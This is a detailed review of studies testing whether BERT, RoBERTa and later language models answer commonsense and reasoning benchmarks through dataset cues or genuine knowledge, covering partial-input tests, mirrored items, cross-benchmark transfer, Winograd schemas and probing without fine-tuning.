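*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives* suggests that the argument task is simply harder. It requires knowledge of public affairs and several steps of reasoning, while word association is enough to answer many COPA questions. Earlier methods that relied on word association scored between 62% and 71%, and BERT trained on the balanced set scored 74.5%. With only 500 questions, BERT's three-point lead over the best of them could be partly due to chance. Mirroring removes cues that lie in the alternatives alone, but it leaves word associations such as the one between "trembled" and "nervous". BERT may have replaced one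 kind of surface pattern with a better one. RoBERTa's score of 89.0% is much harder to explain that way.

The paper also suggests that BERT handles negation badly, as tests by Allyson Ettinger had indicated. Niven and Kao made their mirrored items by negating claims, whereas a mirrored COPA premise usually describes a different event. If BERT represents "Google is a harmful monopoly" and "Google is not a harmful monopoly" in nearly the same way, it will give the same answer to both and score 50%, even if it can otherwise follow arguments. This is compatible with its use of "not" as a cue, because a model can learn that a word tends to appear in right answers without learning how the word changes a sentence's meaning.

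Both explanations are plausible, and the two experiments cannot separate them because the argument task is harder and also uses a lot of negation. Mirrored arguments that reverse the claim without using "not" would help separate them.

### What a partial-input test can prove

Niven and Kao's warrants-only runs and RoBERTa's choices-only runs on COPA are partial-input tests. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a link in the data between the answer and something irrelevant to the task, from a shortcut, which is a model's use of that link. Success on these tests, as on the endings-only test on SWAG, shows that the data contain such a link, but a model given the full input may not use it.

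*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* tests this with edited examples. From two language inference datasets, the researchers chose items that a simple word-based model or a partial-input model had got right, then rewrote the context to change the correct label. In one item, the sentence to judge is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original context, in which she is walking an ox in a lush green field, contradicts the sentence. In the new context, an ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the sentence follows.

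On 600 such items, RoBERTa-Base scored between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% for the eighth, from "neutral" to "follows". A model that kept giving the answer it gave from partial input would get nearly all of the items wrong, and the simple word-based model, given the full input, scored only 16% and 24% on the two halves of the set. RoBERTa had learned to use the context in most cases, although its training data contained many cues.

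This experiment is similar to Niven and Kao's but had the opposite result. It used RoBERTa instead of BERT, and one of its training sets, SNLI, has 570,000 examples, compared with 1,210 in Niven and Kao's. Either difference could matter a lot. Still, the result shows that models trained on data with cues don't always learn only the cues.

Commonsense Explanation is an extreme case. The test gives a false statement and three possible reasons why it makes no sense. For "He drinks apple", the right reason is that an apple cannot be drunk. Kavumba and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large picked the right reason 85.4% of the time without seeing the statement, compared with 93.8% with it and 33.3% by chance. They also found that the strongest cue was the word "not".

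The results for the smaller RoBERTa-Base, however, suggest that it used both the cues and the statement. Kavumba and colleagues separated out the 449 questions that it got wrong in at least one of its three answers-only runs. It answered 62.1% of these correctly with the statement, compared with about 19% without it, if its answers-only score of 82.1% is the average of the three runs. The overall score doesn't show how much it used each. The cue is also somewhat relevant to the task, since explaining why something is impossible often takes a "not".

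Even if a model fails when given only part of the input, the dataset may still contain cues that let a model with the full input succeed without understanding the text. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with an artificial dataset. They add one code word to the context and another to the sentence that the model has to judge. If the context has A, then B in the sentence means that it follows from the context, F means that it contradicts the context, and D means neither. They arrange the other pairs so that no single code word reveals the label. A model that sees only the context or only the sentence can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can get every item right by memorising nine combinations.

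They also looked for such joint cues in SNLI. A BERT model that received only the sentence to judge scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the context raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the remaining items with one apparently useless word. In one of these, adding "camera" to a sentence about a young boy crying leads the model to correctly predict a contradiction, because the training examples that mention a camera tend to describe children smiling at it.

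Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would not see a contradiction between "camera" and a crying boy. But children usually smile for cameras, and knowing that is a small piece of common sense. The example shows how hard it is to separate a cue from knowledge when the cue involves two parts of the input. Niven and Kao face the same difficulty when they dismiss BERT's above-chance results after training on negated items as the product of patterns across claims and warrants.

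Researchers still follow this logic. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) says that a successful partial-input test shows only that a cue exists. To find out whether a model uses the cue, researchers usually test it on new examples that break the cue, or on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. The paper also uses another method, moving a cue within an item without changing the correct answer. If the model's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

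### Recent models that answer from the choices alone

Much larger language models can also pick right answers without seeing the question, and they don't need fine-tuning. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the choices from three benchmarks, with at most 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 11 points more than the fine-tuned BERT-Large scored on the full questions.

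They then tested several explanations. Memorisation of the test questions seemed unlikely, because the models did no better than the baseline when the prompt gave the question but replaced all four choices with the right answer, so that they could find the correct letter only by remembering it. On the two benchmarks other than HellaSwag, the models did worse when they judged each choice alone than when they saw all four together, so part of their success came from comparing the choices. BERT cannot compare choices, because it scores each one separately.

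Some models apparently infer the missing question from the answer choices. Given only the choices from ARC, a set of school science questions, LLaMA-2 guessed a question and then answered it. In 43 cases, it picked the right answer and its question was one that the choices could answer. In 42% of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original. A model that infers the question uses knowledge about the subject, so its success is poor evidence that the dataset is flawed.

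*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the answer choices and not the question. The researchers read 180 of the models' explanations and found some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it did not. The explanations passed three standard checks, but they still may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

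None of this shows what models do when they also have the question. To study that, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built mirrored items from existing questions. They searched six datasets, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa, for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was close in meaning to a wrong answer to the other. The two questions in each pair then share the same two choices, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different answers.

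The search produced 820 questions. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on the original datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 means an identical order). Balepur and Rudinger conclude that no model owed its high rank mainly to choices-only tricks. This conclusion applies only to rankings, because if all twelve models relied on such tricks to a similar degree, every score would be too high but the order would stay the same.

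How accurately a model can answer without seeing the question still depends heavily on the test. Chizhov and colleagues ran the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on several benchmarks with and without the question. On PIQA, accuracy was 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without, where chance is 50%. On Winogrande, whose two choices are single words and so give the model very little information, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 49.8%.

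Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 benchmarks in *BenchMarker* to try to count only the harmful cases of models answering correctly from the choices alone. They flagged a question if the majority vote of three strong models was correct without the question, and the question the models inferred from the choices differed from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but only 6% of the questions met both conditions. The share was 23% on Social IQa and 31% on HellaSwag. These shares are approximate because the program that compares the inferred and real questions agreed with human judges about four times out of five.

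Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of ten recent models. With the full input, the models scored lower on the flagged questions than on the rest, averaging 74% against 79% on HellaSwag and 70% against 78% on CommonsenseQA. On COPA, by contrast, BERT scored 12 points higher on the questions that a model could answer from the choices alone.

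## Does the ability carry over to reworded questions and other datasets?

A model that has learned something general about everyday life should do well on commonsense tests it did not train on, and on questions with small changes of wording. BERT-Large did badly when fine-tuned on SWAG and tested on HellaSwag. Later studies compared more tests, mostly with RoBERTa.

### Transfer between benchmarks

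Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, used five tests: abductive NLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and CycIC, which has general commonsense questions with five choices each. They fine-tuned an ensemble of RoBERTa models on one test at a time, then scored it on the development questions of all five tests. They changed the questions' layout where necessary, but not their content.

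| Trained on | Abductive NLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | **81.9%** | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | **83.5%** | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | **75.6%** | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQa | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | **76.9%** | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | **81.1%** |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |
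| Average share of the lead over chance kept after training elsewhere | 53% | 54% | 70% | 41% | 36% |

Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in all 20 cases where the training and test questions came from different benchmarks. But every score stayed above chance, so some of what the model learned carried over each time.

Kejriwal and Shen measure the drop as a share of the original accuracy. For training on PIQA and testing on HellaSwag, that is (83.5 − 56.4) / 83.5, or 32%. This measure makes losses on two-choice tests look small, because a model that guessed on PIQA would lose only 34%. The average loss is 18% on abductive NLI and 32% on HellaSwag, but the two losses are almost equal after correcting for chance, as the last row of the table shows.

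Kejriwal and Shen consider several explanations for the losses. Differences in difficulty seem unlikely, because the model scored between 76% and 84% on every test after training on it. The number of answer choices doesn't explain the losses either, since Social IQa has fewer choices than HellaSwag but larger losses. The breadth of the training questions also didn't matter much, since training on PIQA, which covers only physical tasks, worked about as well as training on HellaSwag. They conclude by elimination that the model had probably learned biases of the individual datasets, but they did not test this directly.

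On abductive NLI and PIQA, whenever all four models trained on other datasets were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer. Kejriwal and Shen suggest that the models may prefer certain options whatever the question. But this observation supports their case less than it seems to, because each question in these tests has two choices and so only one wrong answer.

The finding applies to BERT only indirectly. RoBERTa has the same architecture and more pretraining, so BERT is unlikely to transfer better, but the size of its losses could be quite different.

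*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) found similar losses with RoBERTa-Large on a partly different set of tests. After training on PIQA, the model scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.8% after training on CommonsenseQA itself. The PIQA-trained model scored 23.0% on ARC, the school science test, where chance is 25%. Training on CommonsenseQA carried over best to each of the other tests. Branco and colleagues think this is because CommonsenseQA contains fewer shortcuts, though they also point out that it covers an unusually wide range of subjects.

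### Does lighter training generalise better?

Fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, which might overwrite general knowledge with details of the training questions. *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuning with two lighter methods. Prefix-tuning keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains a small number of extra ones that feed into every layer. Autoprompt trains no parameters and searches for a few words to add to the input. The models were GPT-2 and BART, which had to write their answers, so the results are more relevant to fine-tuning in general than to BERT or multiple-choice tests.

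In one task, the model writes a sentence that uses a given set of words. Ma and colleagues trained BART on examples that shared few of these words with the test, and separately on randomly selected examples. On BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, fine-tuning scored 34.1 with the random examples and 31.5 with those that shared few words with the test. Prefix-tuning dropped much less, from 33.4 to 32.8. Both training sets were the same size, so the comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliar content.

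The advantage disappeared when the questions themselves changed. Ma and colleagues took 30 questions about typical situations and changed each one slightly so that it had different correct answers. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.3% with fine-tuning, from 53.6% to 42.3% with prefix-tuning and from 43.7% to 30.9% with Autoprompt. With fine-tuning and prefix-tuning, BART repeated nearly half of its old answers. Lighter training helped with new vocabulary, but there is no sign that it made the model more sensitive to changes in a question's meaning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the altered questions may also have been harder.

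### Small changes of wording

In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested BERT itself on altered questions. In one item, the model chooses the more sensible of two statements, "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth". Changing "like" to "hate" in both statements reverses the right answer. They wrote 75 pairs of original and altered items for each of four kinds of change. A pair counts as consistent if the model gets both items right or both wrong, so random guessing would be consistent on 50% of pairs.

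| Change | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Adding words | 26% | 26% |
| Deleting words | 15% | 26% |
| Replacing words | 29% | 27% |
| Swapping two words | 51% | 54% |

As with mirrored items, a model that keeps its choice when the right answer changes gets exactly one of the two questions right, which makes the pair inconsistent. The scores far below 50% therefore suggest that BERT-Large kept its choice in about three quarters of the pairs with added, deleted or replaced words. With 75 pairs, the sampling error is roughly ten points, so these scores are clearly below chance, while the score for swapped words is indistinguishable from chance.

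A pair counts as consistent when the model gets both answers right or both wrong, so a model with 26% consistent pairs could have an accuracy anywhere from 37% to 63%. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT without fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning makes it more sensitive to such changes.

Branco and colleagues used fine-tuned models. They attacked RoBERTa-Large with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with close synonyms to find a version the model gets wrong. They also trained the model with part of each question missing. The argument test in the table is the version with mirrored items.

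| Test | Chance | Full question | Part of the question | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument test | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% (no reason) | 47.6% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% (answers only) | 15.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% (solutions only) | 30.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% (answers only) | 53.6% |

In one ARC question, a student puts off writing down his lab results, and RoBERTa correctly answered that this would affect his ability to write a valid report. When "ability" was changed to "capacity" in one of the wrong options, the model switched to that option, which someone who understood the question would not do.

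The accuracies after the attack are worst cases, because TextFooler searches for changes to each question that make the model answer wrongly. Accuracy can therefore fall below chance, and ordinary rewording would lower it less. Some of the altered questions may also have become unclear. Branco and colleagues accepted looser paraphrases than an earlier study of such attacks had recommended, and they report no human accuracy on the altered questions. This matters most for PIQA, where the two solutions often differ by only a word or two.

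Branco and colleagues conclude that the model relied on shortcuts in every test except CommonsenseQA. The evidence is strongest for PIQA, where removing the goal lowered the score by only six points. On the argument test, the model scored exactly 50% without the claim, as it must on mirrored items, but 78.5% with the claim and no reason. The higher score need not reflect a shortcut, because someone who reads only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly can already guess the fitting assumption, "other search engines do not redirect to Google." Branco and colleagues also looked for individual words that predict the answers and found none strong enough to explain the scores, so the shortcuts remain an inference.

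### Winograd schemas

The Winograd schema is an older test built on small changes of wording. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces it to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Readers work this out from what they know about why officials refuse permits.

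Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to test computers with such pairs. The two sentences must differ by only a word or two, and simple word association must not give away the answer. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Changing the word or two switches the correct answer, so a rule that ignores the change, such as choosing the nearest noun, cannot beat chance.

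The pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. Levesque and his colleagues had predicted that tricks based on word order or other features of words would not work. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that this prediction was wrong, at least for the original set. Trichelair and colleagues had found that word association could help with 37 sentences in that set.

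### BERT after practice on similar sentences

The Winograd set has so few sentences that researchers have to train on other data. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-Large on about 1,300 easier problems of the same kind, which undergraduates wrote for the Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR) dataset. They removed six that also appeared in the Winograd set. They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the two candidates, rather than adding a scoring layer.

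| BERT-Large | All 273 sentences | Association helps | Association doesn't help | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.9% | 73.0% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 71.4% | 81.1% | 69.9% | 55.0% |

The gain was about as large on the sentences where association doesn't help, so BERT had not simply become better at association. Training first on 2.4 million similar sentences from Wikipedia raised the overall score by only three right answers, to 72.5%.

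The last column gives a consistency score for sentences in which the two parties, such as two named people, can trade places. Switching them should also change the right answer. The score evidently counts pairs with both answers wrong as consistent, because an older system scored 90.1% with an accuracy of only 58.8%. The share of pairs BERT got entirely right can be calculated from this score and its accuracy on the original and switched sentences. That share rose from about 31% to 47% after fine-tuning, a larger improvement than the consistency score suggests, but BERT still missed at least one version of more than half of these sentences.

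Kocijan and colleagues also tested whether training on complete pairs helps. They trained BERT on half of the training sentences, either as whole pairs or as one sentence from each pair. BERT scored 70.3% with whole pairs and 66.3% with single sentences. The difference is only 11 questions, but it fits the Balanced COPA results, where training on mirrored questions also made BERT less dependent on cues.

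### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, built a much larger test of this kind. Crowd workers wrote pairs of sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, which kept the subjects varied. Other workers checked the questions and about 53,000 passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues then filtered them with an algorithm called AFLITE:

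1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a vector.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answers from the vectors, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
4. For every question, count how many of the classifiers that did not train on it got it right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest success rates, but only if the rate is at least 75%.
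6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

In the first round, a typical question is missing from the training data of about 50 classifiers. If 40 of those classifiers answer it correctly, its rate is 80% and the algorithm can remove it. Unlike the filter for SWAG, AFLITE doesn't write or replace answers. It also trains the large model only once, so it needs much less compute than retraining BERT in every round.

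In one removed pair, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. A model can solve this pair by matching negative words with negative words. In one pair that was kept, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other.

The filter left 12,282 questions. BERT scored 64.9% on the test portion, RoBERTa 79.1% and people 94.0%. On the common scale, BERT's result is 0.34, close to its 0.32 on HellaSwag, even though the filter used RoBERTa, not BERT. BERT scored 51.9% when given only the blank and the words around it, so those words alone hardly helped. Later models have closed much of the gap with people. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest LLaMA 2 model and 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few solved examples.

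BERT and RoBERTa scored only at chance level when they trained on just the 9,248 filtered questions. The published scores come from models that also trained on the roughly 31,000 questions the filter had removed. Those questions contained cues, but they must also have taught the models something that works on questions without the same cues.

### Scoring pairs instead of single sentences

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to Square One* that scoring each Winograd sentence separately gives models too much credit. They award a point only if the model gets both sentences of a pair right.

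Suppose a model answers four pairs as follows:

| Pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Single points | Pair points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | 2 | 1 |
| B | right | wrong | 1 | 0 |
| C | wrong | right | 1 | 0 |
| D | right | right | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

In pairs B and C, the model chose the same noun for both sentences despite the changed word. A model that always did this would score 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs. Random guessing yields 50% and 25%.

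Elazar and colleagues rescored a RoBERTa-Large model trained on WinoGrande, using only the sentences that still had a partner. They also trained BERT-Large on up to 16,000 WinoGrande questions.

| Model and test | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, original Winograd set | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large, WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| BERT-Large, WinoGrande, 16,000 training questions | 54.9% | 39.3% |
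| Chance | 50% | 25% |

The two columns together show what kind of mistakes RoBERTa made. On the original set, it got both sentences right in 108 of 136 pairs. In the other 28, it gave the same answer to both sentences and so got exactly one right. On WinoGrande, it gave the same answer twice in 74 of 284 pairs and got both wrong in 44.

Pair scores are always lower or equal, but the chance level is lower too, so the drop alone doesn't mean a model did worse. BERT is five points above chance on single sentences and 14 on pairs. But its pair score depends on how the candidates are scored. When Elazar and colleagues used masked word prediction instead of a new layer, BERT got only 27.1% of the pairs right. They also used the same settings for every model, while Sakaguchi and colleagues searched for good settings and trained on all 40,938 questions, which may explain why their BERT did better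 on single sentences.

Pair scoring leaves some cues in place. Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidate nouns from the sentences, which should make them unanswerable. RoBERTa still got about 40% of the original pairs right, and 31% on WinoGrande. In one original sentence, Sam has broken his ankles and walks with crutches, and "they" should soon be unnecessary. "Unnecessary" suits crutches better than ankles, so the changed word can point to the right answer.

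### Did the model learn the dataset, or do the datasets differ?

A model may be less accurate on a new test because it learned patterns specific to one dataset instead of a general skill. Or it may have learned a skill that the new test measures differently. In HellaSwag, for example, the model chooses what happens next, while in abductive NLI it chooses what happened between two events. The official answers may also follow different standards. Kejriwal and Shen were inclined to agree with the models rather than with the official answer to a Social IQa question about a prisoner's last meal.

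The benchmark comparisons by Kejriwal and Shen and by Branco and colleagues cannot distinguish between these readings, because format, subject and labelling change at once. Tests that alter a sentence within one dataset are more informative. Swapping two names in a sentence changes neither the format nor the subject, so BERT's failure on more than half of the swapped sentences is a weakness in the model.

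Transfer between similar datasets can also separate the two readings, if there is a suitable comparison. DPR and WinoGrande both consist of pronoun problems, but Sakaguchi and colleagues found that BERT scored only 51.0% on WinoGrande, close to chance, after training on DPR. DPR has fewer than 2,000 questions, and Elazar and colleagues' BERT scored 51.4% after training on 2,000 questions from WinoGrande itself. BERT could not learn the task from so few examples of either kind, so its low score after training on DPR is not evidence of a failure to transfer. RoBERTa scored 58.9% after training on DPR, about the same as after training on 640 WinoGrande questions. In the other direction, BERT trained on WinoGrande scored 84.9% on DPR, where people score 95.2%.

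Another approach is to train on one dataset and then on some questions from a second, so the model can adapt to the new format. Any remaining benefit from the first dataset is then more likely to be general. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Large on SWAG before CODAH, the benefit was only two points, although the two tests have the same format.

RoBERTa gained more from WinoGrande. Training on it before COPA raised RoBERTa's COPA score from 86.4% to 90.6%. With WinoGrande training but no COPA training, RoBERTa scored 84.4%. Sakaguchi and colleagues caution that the datasets may share biases, but the wording of COPA's alternatives can explain only part of this result, because RoBERTa did far worse when it trained on the alternatives alone. RoBERTa had apparently learned something from pronoun problems that also helps with questions about cause and effect. Sakaguchi and colleagues did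 not report the same test for BERT.

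## What did BERT know before fine-tuning, and what does fine-tuning add?

A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what it learned from books and Wikipedia and what it learned from the training questions. To separate the two, researchers have given BERT few or no training questions and compared its internal calculations before and after fine-tuning.

### How quickly BERT learned SWAG

Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on SWAG with training sets of different sizes. With 64 questions, it exceeded the 59% accuracy that the best ELMo system had reached with the whole training set. But it needed about 16,000 questions to come close to human accuracy, and adding more helped little.

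Training on 64 questions can teach a model very little about the thousands of situations in the test, so whatever BERT used to answer must have come mostly from pretraining. Fine-tuning only had to connect it to the new scoring vector.

However, BERT may have relied on style rather than knowledge of events. The 64 questions contain 192 machine-written endings, which differ from human captions in much the same way regardless of topic. If BERT's pretrained vectors already separate ordinary English from slightly odd English, the scoring vector can learn that difference from a few dozen examples and use it on every question. Since knowledge and style would both produce a fast start, a learning curve for endings without their contexts would help to distinguish them.

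The slower part of the curve is just as ambiguous. Thousands of extra questions could teach BERT how everyday events usually continue, or they could teach it finer differences between human and machine writing. The curve also depends on whether training runs succeed, and they fail more often with small training sets.

### Answering without any training questions

A model that has not trained on a dataset cannot have learned that dataset's cues. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested BERT without fine-tuning. They turned each choice into a complete text S of n words, hid the words one at a time and averaged the log-probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden words:

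score(S) = (1/n) Σ log P(word k | the rest of S)

The highest-scoring choice counts as the model's answer. For example, "turkey" should be easier to restore in "He put a turkey into the fridge" than "elephant" would be in the same position.

*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* uses next sentence prediction instead. For each COPA question, the researchers put the cause before the effect and chose the pair that BERT rated more likely to be consecutive sentences. BERT-Base scored 66.4% and BERT-Large 65.0%.

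The table compares BERT-Large's scores with and without fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of the fine-tuned model's lead over chance BERT-Large already had without fine-tuning.

| Test | Chance | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 25% | 68.3% | 86.3% | 71% |
| COPA | 50% | 65.0% | 76.5% | 57% |
| HellaSwag (video captions) | 25% | 39.5% | 51.7% | 54% |
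| Argument test | 50% | 47.7% | 67.1% | none |

These shares are rough estimates, because BERT scores the choices differently before and after fine-tuning. Still, on the first three tests, more than half of the lead did not depend on fine-tuning. On SWAG, BERT did better with no training questions than the ELMo system did with all of them, so its fast start is not surprising.

Style is still a problem even when models are tested without fine-tuning. RoBERTa did well on SWAG without fine-tuning when given only the endings, perhaps because pretraining leads a model to favour human writing. Much of BERT's 68.3% could come from the same preference.

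The argument test shows the opposite pattern. BERT scored at chance before fine-tuning, which raised its mean accuracy by 17 points or more. Niven and Kao's mirrored items showed that the fine-tuned model did not reliably change its answer when the claim changed. Pretraining had given BERT nothing useful for this test, and fine-tuning seems to have taught it mainly to use cues.

### What a classifier can learn from frozen BERT

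COPA is better evidence of prior knowledge than SWAG because people wrote both alternatives. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* also reports results for BERT-Large with its parameters frozen and only a simple classifier trained on its output. "Easy" questions are those a model can reliably answer from the alternatives alone.

| BERT-Large, frozen | All | Easy | Hard |
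|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence prediction, no training | 65.0% | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Classifier trained on the original questions | 71.7% | 80.5% | 66.3% |
| Classifier trained on original and mirrored questions | 70.5% | 72.6% | 69.1% |

(The Easy and Hard scores in the first row average 63.9%, so one of the three figures must be slightly wrong.)

The classifier trained on the original questions beats next sentence prediction by about 14 points on the Easy questions but only four on the Hard ones, so much of what it learned was probably cues. Mirrored training makes the cues in the alternatives useless, and the classifier still reaches 70.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same questions reaches 74.5%. By this comparison, BERT can get about 20 of its 24 points above chance without any change to its pretrained parameters.

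The remaining four points are a rough estimate of what full fine-tuning adds. With 500 test questions, the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. It is also unclear how much knowledge the frozen vectors contain. The best of the older word-association methods did about as well as the classifier, so word associations could account for nearly all of the classifier's success.

### Filling in everyday facts

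Multiple-choice questions let a model succeed by rejecting bad options. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues set a harder task. They took 11,458 everyday facts from ConceptNet, found a sentence expressing each one, and hid one word in it, as in "Ravens can ___". A model had to rank the hidden word first among about 21,000 candidates.

BERT-Large did so for 19.2% of the facts and BERT-Base for 15.6%, compared with 6.2% for the better of two ELMo models and 4.8% for a program that always gave the most common answer for the type of relation. None of these models was trained on the facts, so BERT must have acquired its advantage in pretraining.

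The score probably understates what BERT had learned. For "A pond is for ___", the official answer is "fish", but BERT's first three choices were "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing". For "Birds have ___", it chose "wings" instead of "feathers". Petroni and colleagues also used only one wording for each fact, and another might have worked better. They therefore call their results a lower bound on what the models know.

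Even a model that has never trained on the test can also use surface cues to answer correctly without knowing the fact. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a model guessing, in a similar test about people, that someone with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian.

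BERT's recall is also easy to disrupt. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took 146 ConceptNet facts that BERT-Large had completed correctly and put a misleading word in front of each. BERT completes "Birds can ___" with "fly", but completes "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". When the misleading word was one that BERT had already ranked fairly high, accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. With randomly chosen words, it fell to 48%.

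Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT matches text to similar sentences from its training rather than recalling facts. But a word that has just appeared in a text often appears again, so training a model to predict words would encourage it to favour that word. The experiment shows that BERT does not reliably use the fact when another clue competes with it, though BERT may still have stored the fact.

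### Negation, roles and unstated situations

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT without fine-tuning on sentences from psychological experiments. One test compared the probabilities of a true and a false completion for sentences such as "A robin is a ___", with "bird" and "tree" as the completions. BERT-Large assigned a higher probability to the true completion in every affirmative sentence, but it also assigned a higher probability to "bird" in "A robin is not a ___" and made the same mistake in every other negated sentence.

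BERT did better on negated sentences that people might actually say. It preferred "difficult" after "Most smokers find that quitting is very" and "easy" when "is" was changed to "isn't". It got all of these negated sentences right, although there were only a few. Ettinger thinks this is probably because such statements are more common in the training text, not because BERT understands negation in natural sentences.

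Fine-tuning can fill this gap in at least one artificial case. Kassner and Schütze pretrained a new BERT-Base model on invented statements such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", where groups of subjects shared the same properties. The model correctly completed about 90% of the statements it had trained on but only about 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Classification is the easier task because it has only two possible answers, while completion requires the model to produce a word. Still, the labelled examples taught BERT a use of "not" that it hadn't learned from prediction alone.

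BERT did better at keeping track of who does what. Ettinger compared sentences such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" with versions that swapped the customer and the waitress. BERT-Large gave the final verb a higher probability in the sensible version 86.4% of the time. The two versions contain the same words, so BERT can use word order, even though its accuracy is also high on SWAG endings with shuffled words. But the preference was often slight, exceeding one percentage point in only 43.2% of the items, while people's completions differed by 23 points on average.

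A third test is closer to ordinary common sense. In one item, a man complains that after a woman kissed him he couldn't get the red colour off his face, and the model has to fill in what he asks her to stop wearing. BERT-Large preferred the expected word (here "lipstick") to two related words (here "mascara" and "bracelet") in 79.4% of the items. When it could choose any word in its vocabulary, its first choice was right 35.3% of the time. Shuffling the words of the first sentence cut this to 17.4%, so the model was also using word order.

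In one test item, snow has piled up so high that a family can't get the car out. When Albert wakes up, his father hands him something. BERT's top choices for the object were a note, a letter, a gun, a blanket and a newspaper, which all fit the second sentence but have nothing to do with clearing snow. The test has only 34 items, so its percentages are imprecise.

### Controls for what training adds

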